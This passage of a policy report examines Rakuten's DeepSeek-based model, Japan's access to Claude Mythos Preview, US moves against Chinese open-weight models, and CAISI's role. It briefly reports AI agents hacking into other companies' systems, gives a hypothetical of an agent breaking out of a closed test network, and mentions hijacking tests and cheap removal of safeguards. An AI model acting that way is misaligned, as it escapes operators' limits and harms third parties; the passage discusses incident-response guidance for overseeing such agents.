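Rakuten was free to build on DeepSeek's work because the MIT License, which DeepSeek uses for R1 and later models, requires only that companies keep the copyright notice. The stronger complaint is that Rakuten promoted a publicly subsidised model as a Japanese achievement without telling customers that it was built on DeepSeek's work, which buyers concerned about political slant or hijacking would have wanted to know.

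The economy ministry and NEDO do not appear to have responded publicly. Using a foreign base model does not seem to conflict with GENIAC's purpose. The programme's website says Nomura Research Institute plans to build specialised models on several open-source ones, without giving their origin. ABEJA, a Tokyo AI company that also takes part in GENIAC, has been more open about its base model than Rakuten was at first. It named a model it released in 2025 ABEJA-Qwen2.5-32b-Japanese, after the Alibaba model it is built on.

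There is a good case for subsidising such work, because Japanese developers have much less computing power than the largest American and Chinese companies, and public money goes further if they improve an existing model. The work also gives Japanese engineers experience with very large systems. But a developer that keeps starting from Chinese weights will depend on Chinese companies for its next major improvement, which works against the aim of relying less on any one country.

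Rakuten AI 3.0 may have inherited weaknesses in DeepSeek's behaviour, although Rakuten's additional training could have reduced them. Finding out would require repeating CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models on Rakuten's version, preferably in Japanese, because the political slant CAISI found varied by language.

The guideline's procurement checklist might not reveal the connection, because a supplier could truthfully identify its model as "Rakuten AI 3.0" without naming the base model. The revised guideline gives officials more reason to ask about the model's design and training data, but asking directly which base model it uses would be simpler. Rakuten's model is not among the five on trial for Gennai.

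### American models for cyber defence

Japan relies on American AI most in cybersecurity. PulseAugur, a site that automatically summarises online posts, reports that Japan's digital minister announced on 3 June 2026 that the government had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic provided access through Project Glasswing, a cyber-defence programme that was expanding to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The summary relies on a single social-media post, so it is weak evidence for the details.

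Mythos Preview is attractive because defenders can use its hacking skill to find and repair flaws in government software before attackers discover them. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind in UK AISI's hacking tests, so early access could give Japan a head start of about that length.

Access does not give Japan control over the model. Anthropic keeps the weights, decides which organisations may use the model and can change its terms. The American government could also restrict exports or put its own agencies first. Japan's digital policy plan raises concerns about this kind of dependence, but the five models on trial for Gennai offer no obvious substitute. The agency chose them for office work, and skill in writing Japanese is of little use for finding flaws in a browser.

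According to press reports, a broader cybersecurity package was expected in November, and the government still wanted access to American models. Buying access from OpenAI or Google as well as Anthropic would protect Japan if one company withdrew, but not if the US government restricted all three.

Downloaded weights, such as those of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, are safer from that risk because nobody can take back a copy that already runs in Japan. The Government Cloud already offered gpt-oss in October 2025. If Claude became unavailable, gpt-oss could serve as a backup for routine office work. Neither gpt-oss nor DeepSeek's models would adequately replace Mythos Preview for finding software flaws.

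## US moves against Chinese models as a group, July to December 2026

Most American restrictions in 2025 named only DeepSeek. In July 2026 another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, and Washington began to debate restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in general. The White House accused Moonshot of copying an American model, the Treasury threatened sanctions, and in November two House committee chairmen proposed keeping all Chinese models out of federal systems. The restrictions in force in December were much narrower. The main federal order still covered only DeepSeek, and private companies remained free to use Chinese models.

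### The accusation against Moonshot

Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. It cost several times less to use than its American competitors, and within days Moonshot stopped registering new users because it was short of computing power. CAISI and UK AISI found it well behind the newest American models in hacking, but on some other tests, including programming, it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

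On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, to develop Kimi K3. He wrote on X that Moonshot had built an internal platform that let it "quickly switch between multiple methods of access to avoid detection", according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. Kratsios accepted that distillation has legitimate uses but objected to companies doing it covertly and on an industrial scale.

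Kratsios said the government had information to support this, but *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence. The public evidence came mostly from outside the government. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a statistical analysis in which Kimi K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on text generated by Claude. But such text is common on the web, as text from OpenAI's models was when DeepSeek trained V3, so the analysis does not show that Moonshot collected it covertly or that Fable generated it.

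In February, Anthropic had made a more specific accusation, that Moonshot had used fraudulent accounts to generate more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, aimed at skills such as coding and reasoning (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Anthropic is well placed to count traffic on its own service. But the exchanges took place before it released Fable, so they support only the claim that Moonshot had distilled earlier models. Hamit also reports that some experts doubted Fable could be the main source of Kimi K3's abilities, because the two models were released so close together. Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers late in training, which would fit Kratsios's wording.

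Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed on 21 July that the authorities were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, but he gave no example in the remarks The Straits Times quotes. A watermark in this sense is usually a hidden pattern that a developer puts into a model's output to recognise it later. If the government published such a pattern and showed that Kimi K3 reproduced it, that would be much stronger evidence than the model's use of Claude's name.

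Moonshot had not responded publicly by 23 July, according to Hamit. China's government had rejected similar accusations before, saying the country's progress came from domestic research, investment and international cooperation.

According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) widened the accusation in September to six companies: Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation.

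Even if all these accusations are true, they are little evidence of the risks to Kimi K3's users, such as how easily an attacker could hijack the model. The accusations matter more to American developers, who lose sales to a cheaper product partly trained on their own models. They also matter for the capability lag, because Chinese developers might fall further behind if American companies could cut off their access to American models.

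### Export controls and sanctions

Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, probably to train its models. The Commerce Department was formally investigating how Moonshot and other Chinese companies had used such chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). New rules that took effect on 19 November require a licence to ship high-end AI chips to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil, with exemptions for US-based companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

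Bessent threatened to sanction companies that stole American technology and to add them to the Commerce Department's Entity List. A company on the list needs a licence to buy American goods and technology, which the department usually refuses. Listing Moonshot could make it harder for the company to train its next Kimi model, but Americans could still download the current one. Z.ai was already on the list when it released GLM-5.2, which anyone could download.

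In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a panel of agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In November the Commerce Department listed the cloud company Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which called its inclusion a mistake. These were the first additions since October 2025, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*, so the department does not seem to have listed Moonshot in the meantime.

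The US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities on 19 October over the alleged theft of trade secrets related to Google's AI technology. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) does not name the five, but the allegation is different from the one about Fable. China's commerce ministry rejected the allegation. A week later, the ministry proposed rules that would let it restrict trade and investment by foreign companies it accuses of infringing Chinese trade secrets.

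### The Homeland Security order against DeepSeek

While officials debated Chinese models in general, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 on 24 July. DHS made the order public on 19 October, and the Federal Register published it the next day. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* confirms that it had been in force since late July. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates Mullin's letter to 26 June, but the other accounts agree on 24 July.

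The order requires agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they already have. They must also remove other companies' products built with "DeepSeek implementations". This would presumably include a document assistant that sends text to DeepSeek's API or one that runs V3.1 on an American server. It is less clear whether the rule covers a version of Meta's Llama trained further on R1's answers, since that model contains none of DeepSeek's weights.

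The order does not cover national security systems, and The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek. ExecutiveGov reports that agencies had 60 days after the order was issued to request exceptions from CISA, and that the secretary must review the order every year. If the 60 days began on 24 July, they ended on 22 September, about four weeks before the public learned of the order. An agency that received the order in July could have applied in time, but an affected software supplier might not have known to ask it to apply.

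Mullin's main reasons concern the hosted service, which could pass sensitive information from officials' questions to the Chinese state. He also warned that the models might contain malware or other security flaws, but the evidence he cited was research on DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is separate software from the model weights. CAISI's hijacking tests would have better supported removing downloaded copies, but press accounts of the order do not mention them.

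The order names only one developer, DeepSeek, so an agency could comply by replacing DeepSeek V4 Pro with Moonshot's Kimi K3, even though the White House had accused Moonshot of theft two days before Mullin signed the order. The House chairmen wanted to close this gap.

### The House report of 20 November

Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, both Republicans, had opened a joint investigation in April. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax as examples of the developers involved. The committees received classified briefings, as well as documents and briefings from three American companies that use Chinese models: the rental platform Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash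 and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The committees examined whether American companies had to choose between expensive US models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

The chairmen, in the report published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, made five findings:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track.
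2. Companies choose them for their cost, near-frontier performance and ease of customisation, and no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance.
3. Much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models, and American companies help supply training data.
4. China releases open-weight models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and its developers have begun to charge for them.
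5. The risks grow as the models become more capable, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

The first finding has reasonable support. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The Chinese share was therefore between 30% and 60%. The chairmen warn that such data could greatly understate use because it omits companies that run the models themselves. But it also omits most customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it could overstate the Chinese share of the whole market.

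The three companies used Chinese models in quite different ways. Anysphere built its own programming model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and DoorDash had deployed several families of Chinese models. According to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support but said its AI ran "overwhelmingly" on American models and that it used Chinese ones only through approved US-based providers. These examples don't show how common such use is among other companies.

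For the second finding, the chairmen report that American models can cost up to 30 times more per token. That figure is the top of a range, and CAISI's tests had shown that price per token is a poor predictor of the cost of finishing a task. Uren adds that the report has no estimate of what companies spend when they run the models on their own servers. The companies also had reasons besides price. Airbnb told the committees that open-weight models offered "full flexibility" and proprietary ones "limited flexibility".

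The third finding is based on the distillation accusations, and the fourth is based partly on official Chinese statements. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy described a plan to create lasting dependence through cheap exports. The chairmen also say that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

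The chairmen compare this with the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. The comparison fits only partly. A company that has downloaded Kimi K2.5 can keep using it if Moonshot raises its prices or Beijing restricts exports, though it could lose access to later versions. A company that uses models through a service like OpenRouter can switch quickly, while Anysphere would have to repeat its own training on another base model. The chairmen's argument that models are harder to trace than equipment is stronger, because anyone can rename and adapt a model file.

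The fifth finding has the weakest published support. Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy" and points out that any AI system may have security flaws that are hard to detect. The finding is hard to disprove, since a Chinese model that passed every test could still have a flaw that the tests missed. According to Yeni Şafak, the chairmen did not establish that the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak. The report has a classified annex, so the chairmen may have stronger evidence than they published.

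Their most concrete example of harm comes from South Korea, where several banks and other financial institutions were breached in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. But the attacker chose that model, and nothing suggests the banks used it. Banning Chinese models from American government systems would not stop an attacker from using one against those systems.

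### What the chairmen take from CAISI

In their foreword, the chairmen write that NIST, CAISI's parent body, judged a model from Zhipu (now Z.ai) to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking to date, but they do not name the evaluation there. If they meant CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2, that judgement was out of date by November, because Kimi K3 had done better on both hacking tests in the joint assessment. If they meant a newer model, CAISI does not seem to have published the evaluation, so outsiders cannot check it.

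The chairmen also write that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in hacking. They cite a September report by an unnamed American developer that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released to a limited group five months earlier. A five-month lag is within the four-to-seven-month range UK AISI had already published. The example is worrying mainly because Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, while anyone can download Zhipu's model and, the chairmen say, remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

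Yeni Şafak's summary of the 12 recommendations names CISA, which would coordinate reports of cyber incidents involving AI, but does not mention CAISI. The chairmen also want the government to get better at finding vulnerabilities in foreign models, which is already part of CAISI's work, and they want standards for identifying where a model comes from, which would suit NIST.

The proposed bans do not depend on how a model performs in tests. The chairmen recommend that the government:

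- prohibit Chinese models in federal systems and in work done under federal contracts,
- remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems,
- stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on them.

The second of these would probably allow a power company to use GLM-5.2 to summarise meetings, but not to help run the grid. The rule on contracts could affect even companies that have never dealt with a Chinese developer. A small firm that writes software for the Agriculture Department, for example, might have to stop using a model from Anysphere, an American company, for that work because the model is based on Moonshot's Kimi.

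To enforce such rules, agencies would need to know which models are in the products they buy. The chairmen therefore propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and components in a product. It could reveal a hidden base model, such as the one in Rakuten AI 3.0, if suppliers were required to list base models and did so honestly. The chairmen also want a national effort to develop American open-weight models, an approach Uren prefers to simply obstructing Chinese ones.

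### The case against a broad ban

In July, when the press reported that the administration was considering a ban or other curbs on foreign open-weight models, 179 startups objected in a letter from the Little Tech Association. They argued that denying them models available abroad would "stifle competition, entrench incumbents, and function as a tax on intelligence". At the largest price difference in the House report, a startup that pays $2,000 a month for a Chinese model could pay $60,000 for an American one, while a competitor in Berlin still paid $2,000. Most startups would find a substitute for less than $60,000, but they would have fewer suppliers to choose from.

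David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, wrote that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop" and that the United States would keep winning if it avoided unnecessary rules. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese models. Huang has a commercial interest in wider use of the models because Nvidia sells chips to those who run them. The startups also have a commercial interest, because they benefit from low prices.

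American AI developers have a commercial interest in restricting Chinese models. OpenAI and Anthropic were under financial pressure in July as they prepared to go public, and critics told reporters that the two companies wanted to eliminate cheaper competition. Anthropic's public complaint was about distillation, which its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called "IP theft and industrial espionage". That is narrower than a demand to ban Chinese models, but Anthropic would also gain from a ban. Its accusations may still be accurate, and it could strengthen them by letting an independent body examine its account records.

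A general ban would also be difficult to enforce. The government could order American websites and cloud companies to stop offering Kimi K3, but copies would remain on private computers and on servers abroad, and people could share them under other names. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CNBC that a ban might conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech because the models are freely available online. According to Outlook India, he and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, preferred procurement rules and public findings about security risks.

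The House chairmen mostly followed the first of those suggestions. The startups' objections apply less to the chairmen's plan than to a general ban, because limits on government purchases would leave everyone else free to use Chinese models. Representative Andy Ogles warned that without action Chinese models could become the default foundation of the global digital economy. Federal purchasing rules would do little to prevent that, because customers in Brazil or Indonesia would still choose the cheapest model that was good enough. An American open-weight model at a similar price would address his concern more directly.

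### Laws, orders and proposals as of December 2026

BOL News' *Trump Bans DeepSeek AI for US Federal Agencies* reports that Congress passed a law in December 2025 limiting the use of DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' systems. No law against Chinese models in general appears to be in force.

| Status | Measure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Congress's restriction of December 2025 | DeepSeek in intelligence agencies' systems |
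| Order in force | Homeland Security order of July 2026 | DeepSeek, and products built on it, in civilian agencies |
| Rules in force | Device bans from 2025 | Mostly DeepSeek, on particular agencies' and states' equipment |
| Rule in force | Export rule of 19 November 2026 | Shipments of advanced AI chips to five countries |
| Bill | No Adversarial AI Act | AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in federal agencies |
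| Recommendation | House report of 20 November 2026 | All Chinese models in federal systems, contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions |
| Threat | Sanctions or an Entity List entry for Moonshot | Moonshot's business and its access to American technology |

The administration could extend the DeepSeek order to other companies without waiting for Congress. Mullin issued the order under a 2018 supply-chain law, after a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of agencies that reviews risks in government technology. The council could also review Moonshot or Z.ai. The government has to make a case against each company under the existing law, whereas a developer's country would be sufficient grounds under the No Adversarial AI Act.

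## Whether the two safety bodies now assess rivals for national security

CAISI assesses a rival's models for national security because the government has told it to. It also tests American models, mostly without publishing the results, and in October 2026 it helped write guidance for developers whose AI agents break out of their limits. By then it had gone through two directors in a few months and had stopped publishing evaluations of particular models. J-AISI looks different, since its guides set out general methods and other Japanese bodies issued the February 2025 warnings about DeepSeek.

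Five questions help separate safety work from the assessment of a rival, and their answers can conflict. For instance, a food agency could test imported and domestic meat for the same bacteria but publish only the results for imports.

| Question | CAISI | J-AISI |
|---|---|---|
| What tasks does it have? | Standards, tests for dangerous abilities, and comparisons with "adversary" countries | Guides, information and international cooperation |
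| Whose models does it publish on? | Mainly Chinese ones, with American models for comparison | Its main guides describe methods, not the results for any one model |
| Does it measure hazards or a rival's progress? | Both | Its guides deal with hazards |
| Who controls it? | The Commerce Department, with growing White House involvement | The ministries and other bodies that jointly set it up |
| Who uses its work? | Developers, officials, and politicians who want restrictions | Organisations that build or use AI, and ministries |

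### CAISI's tasks and teams

President Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in September 2026, and an executive order directed federal agencies to use the term in official communications, according to Executive Gov. CAISI became CAISSI as part of this change. The new name is weak evidence of a new purpose, because the tasks stayed almost the same. SSTI, a non-profit that follows American innovation policy, reproduces the start of the June 2025 announcement, and the task list now on NIST's website matches it nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

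Two of the six tasks on that list are mainly about rivals. One is to compare American systems with those of adversaries, and the other is to look for security flaws in adversaries' systems. A third task is to defend American interests abroad, and the other three are general work on standards, testing and coordination.

CAISI's own summary of its priorities leans further towards competition. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) lists five focus areas:

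- spreading AI through the American economy,
- shaping international conditions so that other countries adopt American AI,
- tracking strategic competition with China,
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI,
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

Only the fourth of the five items on the slide resembles the work of the old AI Safety Institute, and none mentions harm to the public. The slide is a short summary for a particular audience, so its omissions may mean little, but it does show how CAISI's managers wanted to present the centre.

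The division of work inside CAISI looks more like that of a safety institute. NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, last updated on 30 September 2026, describes six teams, which cover agent security, hacking, chemical and biological dangers, the use of AI in real workplaces, partnerships, and "frontier assessment". Only the description of the frontier assessment team mentions foreign systems. That team also tests American models before release and develops methods for comparing costs, the subject of one of CAISI's most disputed findings about DeepSeek. The hacking and agent security teams presumably helped to test Chinese models too, so the page doesn't reliably show how much staff time goes to each country's models.

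### Whose models CAISI publishes on

Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published five evaluations of models from Chinese developers, using American models as the baseline. A reader of only these reports would assume that CAISI works mostly on China.

CAISI's unpublished work seems less focused on Chinese models than its published reports are. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. It added that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, apparently under similar agreements, and that some of the models were still unreleased, but it gave no results. CAISI had published only three reports on Chinese models by then.

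These tests can also go deeper than tests of a public product, because developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. The testers can then find out what a model can do instead of spending time getting past its refusals.

CAISI could publish much more about Chinese models than American ones even if nobody there wanted to embarrass China. It needs an American company's permission to test an unreleased model, and a company that dislikes a published result can withdraw that permission. CAISI doesn't risk losing access when it publishes findings about Chinese models whose weights are already on the internet.

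The effect on the public is the same, though. A hospital choosing between GLM-5.2 and a new American model can read a full CAISI report on GLM-5.2, including the requests the model failed to refuse. If CAISI tested the American model before release and found similar failures, the hospital might never hear of them.

Even the tests of American models are partly about competition. NIST says the companies renegotiated earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, and that the new agreements help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". Officials can't measure how far behind China is without knowing how capable the best American model is. If an unreleased American model is much stronger than the released ones, comparing only released models understates the American lead.

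### The argument from open weights

There is a good case that testing Chinese open-weight models is ordinary safety work. A criminal in Ohio can download Kimi K3 as easily as someone in Beijing, and once he has it, neither government can take it back. An American developer that learns of a dangerous ability before release can delay the model or strengthen its safeguards. With a Chinese model that is already public, the American government can only warn people and help them prepare. To do that, it needs to know what the model can do, and Chinese developers publish few safety results of their own.

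A safety institute with no interest in geopolitics would still test the strongest model that anyone can download, which in July 2026 was Chinese. UK AISI, which ignored nationality in its study of open-weight models, also tested the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The argument justifies some of CAISI's measurements better than others:

| What CAISI measured | What it tells people about safety | What it tells the government about a rival |
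|---|---|---|
| Hijacking, refusals and hacking ability | What an attacker could do with the model, or to its users | How good the rival's engineers are, though this is a minor use |
| Capability lag | How long defenders have before a new ability becomes free to download | Whether the American lead is holding |
| Cost of completing a task | How many attempts an attacker can afford | Whether Chinese products can undercut American ones |
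| Downloads and queries | How many people a flaw could affect | How quickly the rival is winning customers |
| Agreement with party talking points | Which subjects users should check elsewhere | How far the rival's political influence extends |

The first row is plainly safety work. The next three serve both purposes, and CAISI's choice of headline determines which purpose readers notice. If CAISI finds that GLM-5.2 is four months behind in hacking, it could lead with a warning that defenders have four months to fix their systems, or with the news that America is ahead.

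The political test is the hardest to defend on these grounds. A slanted account of Taiwan can mislead a student, but CAISI tests only for the Chinese government's slant. A government can reasonably want Chinese models checked for Chinese propaganda, but this is closer to counter-propaganda than to a general test of whether a model is trustworthy.

The argument also applies to American open-weight models, which criminals can download just as easily. CAISI's DeepSeek report used gpt-oss only as a comparison. If CAISI chose models solely because of their danger to the public, one would expect it to publish full reports on the strongest American open-weight models too.

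### The October 2026 guidance and other general work

In the second half of 2026, the AI hazard that worried Washington most came from American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

In October CAISI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for developers to handle incidents that occur while training or testing a model. According to Executive Gov, these are incidents in which agents act without instruction in ways that undermine the limits their operators have set. The practices fall into five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting.

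The guidance applies to incidents that have nothing to do with China. Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a program on a closed test network, and the agent gets onto the internet and starts copying files from a stranger's server. A developer following the guidance would already be watching for unexpected activity. It would stop the behaviour, make sure the agent was contained before letting it work again, and notify the government.

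The guidance is the best evidence that CAISI still does general safety work. The NSA's involvement shows that the government also regards runaway agents as a security problem, but the guidance addresses danger from a developer's own model, not a rival's. The practices carry out a recommendation in the AI Action Plan, which also asked CAISI to look for Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese models.

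The guidance's practical effect is uncertain because developers can ignore voluntary practices. CAISI drew on its experience testing frontier models and their safeguards, and members of a NIST-run industry group commented on the text. That should make the advice realistic, although companies may also prefer less demanding rules if they expect to follow them.

CAISI did other work of this kind during 2026:

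- In January it asked for information on how to measure and improve the security of AI agents, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026).
- In February it began an initiative on standards for agents, which Collins (2026) describes as covering security research and industry-led protocols.
- In March a report by NIST (2026) drew on three CAISI workshops about monitoring AI systems after release. It collected repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as incident monitoring.
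- Also in March, CAISI began working with the General Services Administration on ways to evaluate AI systems, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. That agency handles much of the federal government's purchasing.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main guide to cybersecurity incidents after a workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST is considering a separate part on misuse and malfunction, since an AI system can give dangerous advice even if no attacker has touched it.

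Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, says in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even when they only book flights. A tester who checks only the final booking would pass an agent that booked the right seat after sending the traveller's passport number to a fraudulent website.

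### Directors, money and the halt in publication

The Associated Press reports that the government hired a CAISI director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, presumably Chris Fall, whom NIST's May announcement quotes as director, resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also been CAISI's acting director. Other staff have left too, but none of the six teams was hiring at the end of September.

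CAISI receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press says is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants Congress to spend more on CAISI, puts the operating budget at $15 million. It estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year for the AI readiness work the Action Plan gave it, which is close to the British institute's budget if the AP's comparison is right. NIST counts 17 tasks from the plan. Split evenly among them, $10 million would provide less than $600,000 a year for each and leave nothing for CAISI's other work.

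CAISI seems to have stopped publishing results for particular models. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. By November, the Associated Press described the centre as having stopped publishing its research, which is a little too broad because its guidance on agent incidents came out in October.

The halt also applied to Chinese models, since CAISI seems to have evaluated none publicly after Kimi K3. During this time, the White House was accusing Chinese developers of theft, Zhipu (Z.ai) had released a newer model, and two House committees were preparing a report on the subject. If the administration had wanted CAISI only to produce bad news about China, it would have had good reason to keep publishing evaluations.

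### Who controls CAISI

CAISI has never had much formal independence. NIST describes it as a research unit that reports directly to NIST's director, although the Associated Press calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. NIST's director is now also CAISI's acting head. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who oversees NIST, announced CAISI's tasks himself.

In November the Associated Press cited two former officials who said that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there, and the article does not identify the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. The account is plausible, but its only sources had already left the government.

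Critics worry that the White House could politicise decisions on subjects such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that CAISI's findings could be changed or toned down to suit the technology industry. This concern is mostly about American models. If CAISI found that a new American model could help a student make a dangerous virus, a public report would be awkward for a president who has asked companies to police themselves. A damaging report on a Chinese model would not create that problem. Officials could publish the report on the Chinese model and withhold the one on the American model, which would distort the overall picture even if neither report had been altered.

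Others think a connection to the White House could give CAISI more prominence, and perhaps more money. A unit with $10 million inside a standards agency can easily write warnings that no senior official reads. If its staff could privately brief the president's advisers on the finding about the virus, the government might persuade the company to delay the model that week. That could do more good than publishing a report two months later.

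Both readings can be true, because an office that listens to CAISI can also tell it what to leave out. When the Associated Press published its account, CAISI had not gained a permanent director, received a larger budget or published new reports, all of which would have been public signs of greater influence. But the arrangement probably did not cause the halt in publication, because Congress was already asking about the halt in August, and in November the former officials described the arrangement as recent.

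CAISI has no obvious place in the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October to coordinate the government's work and keep America in the lead. Hindustan Times reports that the force answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Its four leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None comes from the Commerce Department, which has housed the government's AI testers from the start.

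Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that these appointments show that the administration is framing model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy. He thinks this sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. His criticism does not depend on competition from China. A hiring tool that unfairly rejects older applicants is a hazard to the public, but it is very different from the cyber, biological and chemical risks listed as examples in CAISI's mandate.

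Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. A policy proposal from the Federation of American Scientists warns that no party with the relevant technical expertise is there to catch errors in the classified benchmarking of AI models under Executive Order 14409. It suggests that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. By contrast, when CAISI published its DeepSeek results, outsiders could dispute the prices it had used and rerun the public tests.

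### What officials do with the results

CAISI's results on Chinese models have mostly served as arguments, such as for Representative LaHood's bill and in the House chairmen's report. Restrictions on the models have seldom depended on tests. Agencies banned DeepSeek months before CAISI published anything about it, and the chairmen's proposed bans would apply to a Chinese model however well it performed in tests.

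Results on American models have a more practical use. NIST says its agreements with developers support voluntary improvements to their products. If CAISI finds that an American company's new agent is easy to hijack, it can tell the company before any customer connects the agent to an inbox. DeepSeek learns of a similar weakness in its own model when everyone else does. It can still fix it in the next model, but people will go on using copies of the old one.

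CAISI therefore seems to help American developers repair their models and to help other people judge Chinese ones. This is partly because of who cooperates with it and partly because it is officially the American industry's main contact in government, so it is not a fully neutral examiner. A Brazilian ministry comparing Kimi K3 with GPT-5.5 might reasonably trust CAISI's hacking scores, because CAISI explains how it obtained them, but give less weight to a press release that declares one country the winner.

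The frontier assessment team also writes unpublished briefings and memos for the government about the state of AI. These may matter more than the published reports, and they could be continuing during the halt.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, raised a different doubt with the Associated Press. He asked what role is left for government testers if the largest companies are setting up their own evaluation systems or hiring outside firms. One argument for government testing is that a company can limit an outside firm's access or stop using it, but CAISI has much the same weakness because its agreements are also voluntary. Its role may be more secure with open-weight models, which it can test without anyone's permission.

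### Replacement, addition or neglect

Three explanations for what has happened to CAISI imply different outcomes. If assessing rivals had replaced general safety work, that work would have dwindled while reports on China continued. If the government had added assessing rivals to CAISI's existing tasks, both kinds of work would have continued. If it had neglected CAISI, both would have suffered.

The evidence up to July 2026 best fits the view that CAISI added assessments of rivals to its safety work rather than replacing that work. It published five evaluations of Chinese models, but it also tested American models before release, held workshops on monitoring and worked on the security of agents. The case for replacement rests mainly on wording, such as the missing "safety" in CAISI's name and the focus areas in the March slides. This wording matters because managers use priorities to decide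 what to drop when they run short of time, but it is weaker evidence than the work CAISI has done.

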